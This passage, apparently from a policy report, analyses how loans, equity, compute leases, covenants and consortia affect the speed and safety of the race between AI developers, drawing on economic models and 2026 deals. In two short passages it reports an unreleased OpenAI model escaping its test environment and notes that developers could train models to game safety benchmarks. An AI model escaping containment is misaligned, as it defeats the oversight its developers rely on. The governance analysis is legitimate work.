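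They also tried a second definition, in which the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many of the values they tested, it was better to subsidise the less careful developer, because that developer is quicker to give up safety when a rival pulls ahead. It cuts corners to stay competitive if the careful developer gets the subsidy, and the careful one may not be able to make up for this with its own safety work. Subsidising the less careful developer reduces the pressure on it and lets it spend more on safety, while its careful rival gives up little safety in response.

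The model is evidence against the simple argument that money for the more careful developer must reduce risk, but it doesn't show that a donor should fund reckless developers. The size of the effect depends on how far apart the two developers are, how steep the trade-off is and how productive each kind of work is, and its sign changes within plausible ranges of these values. The developers in the model also want to win, and they value safety only because a disaster would make them lose the prize and perhaps more. A developer that cared purely about safety would behave differently. The model also doesn't cover a careful developer that has to spend the loan on safety.

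Most of these results were found numerically rather than proved. The equations have no convenient solution, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's choices to the other's until neither wanted to change. They repeated this for many combinations of parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. The number of developers is fixed, so a loan cannot create a new one or save one from bankruptcy. The developers all choose once, at the same time, so they cannot slow down after seeing a warning or build on an earlier lead.

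### The number of developers

A loan can keep an additional developer in the race, so a lender's decision can affect how many developers compete. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival.

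If a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives goes up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms than that, they can expect to benefit from achieving AGI.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and carries a 10% risk of doom whoever builds it, and every firm loses 300 if doom occurs. Winning is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. Losing is worth −30, because the losers share the risk without getting the prize. If every firm is equally likely to win, AGI is worth an average of 15 to each firm when there are two, zero when there are three, and −7.5 when there are four. All four would be better off if nobody built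 AGI, but each would still rather win than lose. Dziuda gave a similar explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can reduce the risk of doom when there are few firms, but they increase it when the number of firms is above the critical number.

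The same example, in a simpler race than the paper's, suggests why. A firm that moves resources from safety to speed improves its chance of winning now, which is worth 60. But winning now ends the race, so the firm gives up whatever it expected to get if the race continued. When every firm has more resources, the race ends sooner, and this expected value moves toward the average result. With two firms, it rises toward 15, so the gain from winning now falls toward 45 and each firm has less reason to sacrifice safety. With four firms, it falls toward −7.5, so the gain rises toward 67.5 and each firm has more reason to sacrifice safety. This calculation assumes that the risk depends on the share of its resources that a firm uses for safety.

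Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them well enough to work on both safety and capability. Her advice concerns support for every firm, whereas a lender usually chooses one, but it still bears on whether to finance a newcomer. A loan to an established developer changes how much compute one competitor has, while a loan to a start-up that would otherwise have closed also adds a competitor.

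Under other assumptions, adding competitors can have the opposite effect. In an earlier model of races toward a dangerous prize by one of the same three economists (Polborn, 2025), additional players make everyone less reckless. The danger in that model comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. A lender who helped a more careful competitor might therefore change very little.

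### The prize and the shared danger

A developer in a race has two reasons to go faster than the developers would choose together. It can win business from its rivals, and other people bear most of the risk that its speed adds. In his paper on races, Gan tries to separate these two reasons, using the same takeoff scenario as his arrival formula, with three developers.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. Developers deciding together need a reduction of 0.25 percentage points to offset the value they lose by receiving their profits a month later. A developer deciding alone counts only its own third of the hazard, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75 points. The risk of losing the commercial prize to a rival adds 7.5 points, so it would wait only if a month removed about 8.3 points.

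With N developers, the complete formula is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is now the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of what the developers stand to earn, and κ is how much a head start helps. Gan sets r at 0.25% and π at 0.5. He then chooses κ so that three developers would settle on using half of their compute for research. At the resulting value, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The contest's large share of the 8.3 points is thus mostly a result of how he fitted the model, and it is not evidence about real developers.

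The next table shows what happens when he removes each cause.

| Situation | Share of compute used for research | Arrival (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | not given | 33% |
| The prize goes to a developer at random, but each counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
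| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between the race and the common rule. If the developers already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A developer that ignores two thirds of the hazard is three times as willing to take risks for the prize.

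The split also depends on how dangerous the race is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference when Gan removes it first and 20% when he removes it second. The average is 44%, so by that measure the shared hazard is the more important cause.

Cutting research to 0.06% of compute would nearly halt it, and no government is likely to enforce such a rule for almost six years. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months. Under that rule, developers use 7.7% of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

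If one developer slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls only 27% as much as under the common rule. When that developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. The effect is small mainly because two thirds of the hazard comes from the other two. If they had not slowed down at all, the chance would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response lowers it by only about 4 more percentage points. They slow down because each now expects to win half the time instead of a third, and so has more to lose from a catastrophe.

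A lender who persuades one borrower to slow down should therefore expect a modest benefit. The slower developer also gives up most of its chance at the prize, so it has a strong reason to break the agreement.

### Why the models disagree about extra compute

Gan did not study loans, but his equations imply that a loan's effect on speed depends on the number of developers. With three developers, each could use up to 95% of its compute for research but chooses 50%, because more would be too dangerous even for the developers themselves. If one of them had 100 units of compute and borrowed 10 more, it would still want only 50 units for research and would use the rest elsewhere, so the loan would add no speed. With four developers, all of them race at the 95% limit, and a loan would add speed immediately. The earlier estimates of speed were based on the assumption that the borrower divides new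 compute among its activities in the same proportions as before, which falls between these two cases.

| Model | Effect of more compute | Effect of another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Not modelled, but a wider lead makes the winner safer | Usually more danger |
| Jensen and colleagues | Less safety for identical developers if θ is above α/β, otherwise more | Not modelled |
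| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Always earlier arrival; less risk with few firms, more with many | More danger |
| Gan | No added speed unless developers have run out of compute for research | More danger in the cases he calculated |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what limits the developer. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, the limit is the price of compute, so the developer always uses more compute when it gets cheaper. In Gan's model, the limit is the developer's own fear of catastrophe. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it is a fixed budget split between speed and safety. Anthropic has said that safety research competes with model development for compute, which suggests that real developers have a binding budget. OpenAI's refusal of its safety team's requests for chips is consistent with this.

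The models also differ in where a new competitor gets its resources. In one calculation by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a newcomer draws on a fixed pool, while in Gan's model it brings its own compute. If each developer's hazard in Gan's model stays the same as the number of developers grows, each may do less research, but total risk still rose in every case he calculated, from one developer to five. A lender can tell which assumption is closer to its situation by asking whether its loan pays for new chips or moves existing ones.

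Whether rivals follow a developer that slows down is also disputed. The Harris School of Public Policy reports that in its researchers' model, rivals should slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model with three developers, rivals follow a small change if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is worth less, they move in the opposite direction. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary, so rivals would not react to a small loan.

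Unlike these four models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) follows a race as it unfolds. Its two firms can pause or speed up at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. When the firms are level with each other, both pause if they are slightly ahead of safety research and both race if they are further ahead. A loan that brings capability forward by a few weeks could therefore matter more than its size suggests, if it takes the firms past the point where they would have paused. Faster safety research does not necessarily prevent this, since in one version of the model the firms can still end up racing even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can.

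### What a lender would need to find out

The most important unknown in the model by Jensen and colleagues is whether θ is above α/β. They point to experiments in which, as language models grew, helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. If α and β are roughly equal, θ is above α/β when a 1% gain in performance makes a system more than 1% less safe for the same safety effort. A laboratory could estimate this for ordinary failures by training models of several sizes with different amounts of safety work. But the failures that matter most are rare and might appear only in systems more capable than any tested so far, and Ren and colleagues showed how easily benchmarks meant to measure safety can measure general capability instead.

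A lender also has to judge how much a small lead improves a developer's chance of winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage in performance greatly improves that chance. Sales data can show how quickly customers switch after a rival releases a better model. If they keep switching quickly, no lead is final and developers have less reason to cut corners to gain one. But these data cannot show whether the first developer to automate AI research would gain a permanent advantage.

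A lender can more easily find out whether the borrower is short of compute, by asking how long its research projects wait for chips and what it would run next if it had more. Competitors are also easy to count, although there is some disagreement about which ones are serious. But an estimate of who is ahead may be wrong if companies keep their best systems private.

Carefulness is harder to judge, because the models define it by what a developer believes about the difficulty or cost of avoiding disaster, and a lender sees only what the developer says and does. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted similar safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence about how well such measures work over time. It also notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. A developer's past conduct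 under light competition therefore may not predict how it will act in a close race.

In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment when OpenAI had not won the race. This is some evidence that every developer, not only the winner, adds its own risk of disaster. If so, there is less support for funding the careful developer, since Jensen and colleagues found a dependable benefit only where the winner alone can cause a disaster.

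For a loan as small as the illustrative one, the rivals' response may matter less than all this suggests. If β is 0.5, the 5 units for capability research raise the borrower's chance of winning only from 33.3% to 34.4%. With odds of safety of 19 to 1 and θ at 1.5, the equations imply that the rivals' odds of safety change by less than 1%, whether d is 0 or 1. The borrower's odds rise by 32% if it honours the request and fall by 13% if it diverts the compute. These calculations leave out the possibility that a rival's investors see the deal and decide to match it, which could have a much larger effect. Apart from that possibility, the lender mainly needs to find out what a recipient will do with the chips.

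## Choosing the form of finance and its conditions

How a developer uses compute depends partly on the financing terms. A loan, a share purchase and a supply of computing time can each provide the same amount of compute, but they give the developer different reasons to hurry and the financier different ways to restrain it.

### Debt and limited liability

Debt can make a company take more risk, because its shareholders can lose no more than they put in. *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (Brander and Lewis, 1986) models this effect in two competing firms. Each firm chooses how much to borrow, then how much to produce, before it knows whether the market will be strong or weak. If its profit is too small to repay the debt, the lenders take whatever there is and the shareholders get nothing. Shareholders who control the firm therefore plan only for strong markets, where extra output pays best.

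Suppose each unit of output earns z minus the total output of both firms, and z is equally likely to be 105 (a strong market) or 75 (a weak one). A firm without debt plans for the average, 90. Firm A then takes on a debt of 700, more than it could earn in a weak market. Its shareholders get nothing in a weak market whatever they do, so they plan as if z were certain to be 105.

| Situation | Output of A | Output of B | Average profit of A before repaying debt | Average profit of B before repaying debt |
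|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has debt | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| Only A owes 700 | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Both owe 700 | 35 | 35 | 700 | 700 |
| Both owe 700 and their lenders choose output | 25 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A gains by borrowing because B retreats. But B would rather earn 700 than 625, so it borrows too, and both earn less than they would have without debt. The lecture notes *Capital Structure and the Product Market* liken this to the prisoners' dilemma.

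The lenders would choose a lower output. They get their 700 in a strong market in any case, so they care only about what is left in a weak one. Brander and Lewis point out that the shareholders of both firms might be better off if lenders ran both, but neither firm would hand over control alone, because it would lose ground to the other.

The effect in Brander and Lewis's model depends on a real chance of default. It therefore applies poorly to Anthropic, which held about $131 billion before its IPO. It applies much better to the neoclouds, which owe several times their yearly revenue, and investors have priced in a high chance that CoreWeave defaults. Debt is therefore more likely to make neoclouds build too many data centres than to make Anthropic race harder. The model also holds each firm's equipment fixed, whereas a chip loan adds equipment, so a developer may speed up simply because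 it has more chips.

### Evidence that debt can soften competition

Theory doesn't settle whether debt makes a firm compete more or less aggressively. In the original model, the result reverses if extra effort is most profitable in bad times, as advertising might be. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy Costs and the Theory of Oligopoly*, found that a fixed cost of bankruptcy gives indebted firms a reason to produce more. If the cost is proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. Povel and Raith (2004) list later models in which debt makes a firm more aggressive and others in which it makes a firm less aggressive.

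The best-known evidence comes from American supermarkets, many of which went through leveraged buyouts in the late 1980s. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company must then repay. Chevalier (1995), in *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, found that when a chain announced a buyout, the market value of its local rivals rose. Other chains were also more likely to enter or expand in a local market where many of the existing stores had gone through buyouts. Both findings suggest investors and rivals expected the indebted chains to compete less hard.

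*Do LBO Supermarkets Charge More?* (Chevalier, 1995) found that prices rose after a supermarket chain's leveraged buyout if its local rivals also had heavy debts. Prices fell if the rivals were few and had little debt, and these falls were associated with the indebted chain leaving the market. The rivals may have cut prices to drive it out.

The supermarket studies are weak evidence that debt would slow an AI developer, because a buyout adds debt without adding shops, whereas a chip loan provides chips. Supermarkets also have no prize for finishing first. But the studies do suggest that if debt slowed a developer, better-funded rivals would take its customers. A lender who wants a slower race therefore gains little by burdening one developer with debt if Google can expand in its place.

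### What lenders care about

Lenders favor caution about risks to repayment, since they gain nothing else from a borrower's success, but those risks are not the same as risks to other people.

Suppose a borrower owes a lender $100 million and is considering releasing a model early. The early revenue would cut the chance of default from 5% to 4%, which is worth $1 million to the lender if default would wipe out the loan. The early release would also add a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that ruins the borrower and does $100 billion of harm to outsiders. That risk costs the lender $100,000 on average and costs outsiders $100 million. The lender still gains $900,000 on average, so it has a financial incentive to approve the release.

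Shareholders also have little reason to consider harm beyond what they could lose, since their losses are limited too. Making developers or their financiers liable for more of the harm would help, but no financier could pay for a large enough catastrophe. The lender's caution also doesn't help much when a guarantor has taken on the risk. In Anthropic's June deal, the holders of the class A debt rely mainly on Broadcom for repayment, so they have little reason to examine what Anthropic does with the chips.

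### Equity and control

Equity has one clear advantage for safety, which is that the developer owes no payments on fixed dates and so can slow down without defaulting. But shareholders gain from any increase in the developer's value, including increases that come from beating a rival, while lenders mostly don't.

Shares may also carry votes, although even very large investors have not always received them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites reporting that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in 2024. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least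 one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

A safety-minded investor who buys listed shares gets much less than this. A $1 billion purchase would have been about 1.2% of the shares sold in Anthropic's IPO, and a far smaller part of the company. An early investor can ask for a board seat or a veto because the developer has few other offers. By the same reasoning, early investment also speeds up a developer the most.

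### Owning several rivals

An investor who owns shares in several rivals gains less when one of them beats another. In the example with two firms and no debt, if each firm's managers gave the other firm's profit half as much weight as their own, each firm would produce about 25.7 units instead of 30. With equal weight, each would produce 22.5, and their total output would be the same as a monopoly's.

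Economists disagree about whether managers behave this way. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) found higher airline fares on routes where the competing airlines had more large shareholders in common. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone, 2022) re-examined the data and attributed the correlation to the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines.

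Weaker competition normally harms customers, but in a dangerous race it could protect everyone else. In Gan's model, three developers deciding together would be willing to wait in return for a much smaller reduction in hazard than one deciding alone would require. An owner with full control of all three would make the same choice as the group.

Nobody is close to having that control, and investors with stakes in several AI companies often have other interests. Google owns part of Anthropic and builds competing models. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, so a faster race brings it more orders whoever wins. An index fund fits the theory better, but it has little influence over any one developer's research.

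The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed share ownership as a way to govern AGI. Under his Open Global Investment model, companies regulated by their host government would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. Bostrom compares this arrangement to a double veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and its host government.

Bostrom's investment model would spread profits and some influence more widely, but it would not necessarily slow developers down. Money paid for new shares goes to the developer, while money paid for existing shares goes to whoever sells them, so some people have suggested that governments buy only existing shares. Heavy buying would still push up the share price, and the developer could then raise more money from its next share issue. Critics object that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall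 for founders and early investors who, they think, made the world less safe. Bostrom answers that governments could tax the gains.

### Compute in kind

Supplying compute gives a financier more control than supplying money, because the financier can see how much compute the developer uses and can stop supplying it. The FTC's study shows how cloud companies have used this control. It covers documents up to September 2024, with many details blacked out, and contains no legal conclusions.

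All three partnerships required the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if its partner ran out of money. The cloud companies also gave the developers discounts, some of them much larger than those they advertised publicly.

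Several partnerships also limited the developer's dealings with other clouds. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, although OpenAI has since arranged compute elsewhere, including at the Ohio site. At least one developer in effect could not release a new model itself before putting it on its partner's cloud. Suppliers can therefore already influence when a model comes out, and a financier could use the same kind of term to require outside safety tests before release.

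Cloud companies also had extensive rights to information about their AI developer partners. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. A lender who asked for monthly figures on how much compute a developer uses for safety work would be asking for less than cloud companies already get.

The cloud companies wanted this information for their own businesses. All three also build AI models. FTC staff found that one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and that at least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. This kind of finance can therefore speed up both the developer that receives the compute and the one that supplies it.

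A developer that pauses for safety reasons achieves less if its supplier has the right to carry on with the same technology. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Other developers may lose compute in the meantime. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Some of these start-ups would have been competitors, but a safety group that needs a few hundred chips for a month faces the same shortage.

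### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic began renting compute from SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and trains the Grok models. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and some capacity at the newer Colossus 2. SpaceX described the deal as a way to make money from unused capacity, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute*.

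Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). But either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026). A week later Elon Musk called the deal a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. According to CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*, he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out but said SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

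Anthropic's own prospectus later showed longer and larger commitments. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings.

| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, under two agreements |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
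| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

Anthropic's compute agreement with SpaceX is worth at most $84.5 billion, according to Anthropic documents reported by Reuters and cited in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). That maximum is a poor guide to what Anthropic is bound to pay, because it can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

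The lease helped both Anthropic and SpaceX compete. The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic is only for six months* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google could not supply new capacity fast enough and that Anthropic raised its usage limits for programmers as soon as it had the SpaceX chips. The chips were mainly for serving customers, but they may have freed other chips for research. SpaceX's AI division had lost nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter, and the original rent alone from Anthropic came to $3.75 billion a quarter. Musk planned to have more than a million chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year.

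Business Standard reported that SpaceX had also agreed to supply Google with compute for $920 million a month from October. If the leased chips would otherwise have sat idle, these deals increased the compute developers were using and gave SpaceX money to buy more. If SpaceX would soon have used the chips to train Grok, the deals mostly moved compute from one developer to two others.

Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's chips is short, and SpaceX, a rival, can terminate it and has said when it might do so. A safety-minded lender might want similar terms, but SpaceX would be most tempted to take its chips back when compute is scarce and the race is close. Anthropic would then lose capacity for reasons unrelated to how carefully it behaves, and that prospect might lead it to rush to use the chips while it still has them.

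### Do fixed payments make a pause costlier?

Anthropic must pay for most of the compute it has ordered, even if it doesn't use it. Such debts put less direct pressure on a developer to keep going than people who worry about them often say, because pausing doesn't change the amount it owes.

A fixed commitment to buy compute removes the savings from pausing research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a month on compute for research. If it rents by the month, stopping research for three months saves $3 billion. If it has signed a long contract, stopping saves nothing unless it can find another use for the chips, and running them costs almost nothing extra. A pause also becomes dangerous to the company if it needs revenue from new models to pay its bills.

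Anthropic could afford a short pause. Its five largest contracts may eventually cost about $103 billion a year. Even if it earned nothing, the $131 billion it held before the IPO and the $81.3 billion it raised would cover about two years at that rate, excluding wages and other costs. If it paused only training, it would keep most of its revenue for some time. But during a pause of several years, customers would probably move to rivals with better models.

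OpenAI stopped frontier training in August 2026 after a model escaped its test environment, and Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer. Both had signed enormous contracts for compute, so these commitments did not make a pause impossible. But the pauses lasted weeks and the companies kept serving customers, so their revenue was never at stake. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether they would have paused for longer with smaller financial commitments.

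The right to end its SpaceX lease early could save Anthropic a lot of money. Three months' notice would have cost $3.75 billion under the original terms. Under the later terms it would cost about $9.3 billion at full delivery, which is still far less than paying until 2029.

A lender could make a pause cheaper by agreeing in advance to postpone payments during one. In Anthropic's June deal, three months' interest on the A2 and B debt comes to about $440 million once the vehicle has drawn all of it. The lenders would lose little if interest kept accruing during the pause. An outside evaluator would have to confirm that the pause was for safety, because a borrower short of cash would otherwise have a reason to announce one.

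### Conditions for safety

A covenant is a condition in a financing contract that gives the financier a remedy if the borrower breaches it. A safety covenant is useful only if somebody can check whether the borrower has kept it and the financier has a reason to enforce it.

Paying in instalments is the easiest condition to enforce, because the financier only has to withhold the next payment. It is also a donor's main leverage, since a donor has no claim to repayment. Apollo and Blackstone already release money as racks arrive, and a lender could add safety steps to the same schedule. It could verify that the borrower has filled research posts or given an outside evaluator access, though it would struggle to verify that the borrower's systems have become safer. The first instalments should pay for safety work, since in Gan's model early work protects against more of the danger. The lender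 may be less willing to withhold money later, because a half-equipped data centre earns nothing until somebody pays for the rest.

Reserving compute for safety work takes less resolve, because a cloud provider can give the safety team its own machines and refuse access to everyone else. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules on a regulator's behalf. The records would show who used which chips and for how long, but not whether the developer had withdrawn its own chips from safety work or whether an experiment was really about safety. A lender needs company-wide compute figures to check the first and expert reviewers to check the second.

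An outside auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised, followed its release procedure and reported failures, but can't confirm that a model is safe when no reliable test exists. A commercial lender would probably insist on receiving the audit report, as it does with financial accounts, but might not care about the findings unless they threatened repayment. The contract should therefore state what happens after a bad report. The lender should also choose and pay the auditor.

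### Tying the price to safety

Banks have tried tying loan interest rates to public goals. In a sustainability-linked loan, the rate falls if the borrower meets environmental or social targets and may rise if it misses them. The borrower can spend the money on anything. The first well-known example was a 2017 loan to the Dutch health-technology company Philips, with a rate tied to a sustainability rating.

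The adjustments are usually small, often a few hundredths of a percentage point. An adjustment of 0.05 points on the $35 billion for Anthropic's chips would be worth $17.5 million a year, about what Anthropic spent on compute every eight and a half hours in the first half of 2026. At that rate of spending, moving another 5% of its compute to safety would have cost about $900 million a year. A discount would have to be about 2.6 percentage points to cover this. That is nearly as large as the gap between the yields on the debt Broadcom guaranteed and the debt it did not, so only a financier willing to give up a great deal of money could offer it.

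Borrowers can also choose easy targets. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that borrowers who disclosed little about their sustainability-linked loans later did worse on sustainability scores than those who disclosed more. Measures of AI safety are weaker than measures of pollution. A developer whose interest rate depended on a benchmark could train its models to pass it, or choose a benchmark on which scores rise with general capability anyway. Payments for verifiable effort, such as giving evaluators early access, are harder to game than payments for a score, though they guarantee less.

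### Would anyone enforce a breach?

The harshest conditions require the borrower to repay early or lose access to the chips. A missed report or a refused inspection is easy to prove in court, but "inadequate safety" is not.

Commercial financiers have little incentive to use these remedies. Taking the chips away from Anthropic, for instance, could trigger Broadcom's guarantee, and a supplier that guarantees its customer's debts would be very unlikely to want to declare that customer in default. Repossession also might not slow the race, because the highest bidder for the chips may be another developer. A lender worried about the speed of the race could require in the contract that chips repossessed after a safety breach go to outside safety researchers for a time, but it would have to accept less than the chips' market value.

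The lender and borrower can also agree to ignore a breach. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024), which extends Brander and Lewis's model of debt and competition, finds that renegotiation can destroy a contract's power to commit a firm when both sides have the same information. The contract may keep some of that power when one side knows more than the other. Safety covenants are especially vulnerable to renegotiation because outsiders bear most of the harm from a breach, so the lender and borrower may both gain by waiving them.

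One remedy is to make the contract hard to change. The lecture notes on capital structure suggest issuing publicly traded bonds, because many small holders cannot easily renegotiate. But small holders have little reason to monitor a developer. A better arrangement for safety might be a single lender that monitors the developer closely and an independent trustee who must approve any waiver. The trustee should have no stake in the loan and should answer to someone other than the borrower.

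Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Apollo and SpaceX have all made deals with AI developers, but none of the published terms tie money, price or access to safety. Many of the contracts are confidential, so such terms could exist unpublished. The closest thing in the FTC's study is OpenAI's promise, when Microsoft gave up its board seat, to hold regular meetings with stakeholders and strengthen collaboration on safety and security. This gives Microsoft a way to get information but no published right to act on it.

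The Brazilian government reduced deforestation in the Amazon by making rural credit conditional on compliance with environmental and land-title rules, which shows that financial conditions can work. Satellites could detect cleared forest, and the condition applied to lenders across the region, so farmers could not avoid it simply by switching banks. AI developers can still avoid a condition by switching lenders, unless lenders agree on the same conditions.

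## Deciding whether to pool lenders or developers in a consortium

A consortium is a group of lenders or developers that pools money or compute under shared rules. It could make safety conditions harder to avoid. It could also speed up the race, because people usually form such groups to do more than they could alone.

### What each kind of pool changes

Lenders who set loan conditions together can also lend more. If ten banks may each lend at most $1 billion to one borrower, a $5 billion loan requires at least five of them. Some banks were close to such limits in late 2026, so a lenders' group formed then might have financed chips that no single bank would. Such a group slows the race only if it refuses loans that its members would otherwise have made.

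A consortium of lenders would need to include far more than banks, because Google and Amazon can pay for compute out of profits, and Nvidia and Broadcom back their customers' financing with their own credit. Voluntary groups of lenders can also break up. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with climate targets, lost the largest American banks around the start of 2025 and closed that October.

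Developers who share compute can run an experiment once instead of each running it separately, and can use machines that would otherwise sit idle. Both let them do more with the same chips, which speeds up capability research unless the developers also agree to do less of it.

A joint facility built by several states slows the race if it replaces their separate projects and they stop training frontier models elsewhere. It speeds up the race if it adds a competitor, or if it brings in public money for chips that nobody would otherwise have bought.

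### Less duplication can mean less research or more

The standard economic model of this problem in ordinary industries comes from Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In it, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much research to do before they compete for customers. Research of x lowers a firm's own production cost by x and its rival's by φx, where φ, the spillover, is the share of the findings that leaks to the rival.

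Suppose that the first customer would pay 60 more than the product costs to make, that the price falls by 1 for each unit sold, and that research of x costs 2x². If the firms decide separately, each chooses

x = 60(2 − φ) / (18 − (2 − φ)(1 + φ))

If they decide on research together but still compete for customers, each does

x = 60(1 + φ) / (18 − (1 + φ)²)

Firms that decide together do more research than firms that decide alone whenever φ, the share of findings that leak to a rival, is above one half. A firm that decides alone ignores how its research affects its rival. When most findings leak, the research helps the rival by lowering its costs, and firms that decide together do more of it because they count that benefit. When few leak, the research mainly takes customers from the rival, so they do less.

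A consortium may also change φ itself, because its members may share findings that they used to keep secret.

| Arrangement | Spillover | Research spending per firm | Fall in each firm's production cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.2 | 93 | 8.2 |
| Firms decide together but keep findings secret | 0.2 | 38 | 5.2 |
| Firms share all findings but decide separately | 1 | 28 | 7.5 |
| Firms share all findings and decide together | 1 | 147 | 17.1 |

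Sharing ends duplication in the last two rows. When the firms still decide separately how much research to do, they spend 70% less and progress slows by only 8%. When they decide together, they spend 58% more and progress more than doubles. So even if a lender knows that a consortium will avoid duplicated work, they can't tell whether research will speed up without knowing who decides how much to do.

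Gan models a more extreme version of the third row, in which every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. In his model, no developer can get ahead and each takes into account the full hazard its research adds, so they all slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real publication falls short of this because any delay gives the publisher a head start, developers keep some work private, and foreign rivals read the findings too.

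The best-known evidence comes from SEMATECH, which fourteen American chipmakers and the US government formed in 1987 to catch up with Japanese rivals. In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996) reasoned that members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to research whose benefits leak to other firms, and fallen if it mainly let them share work. They compared the accounts of members with those of other American semiconductor firms and estimated that members cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year. SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year, half of it from the government, so total research spending probably fell even if the members' accounts left out their dues.

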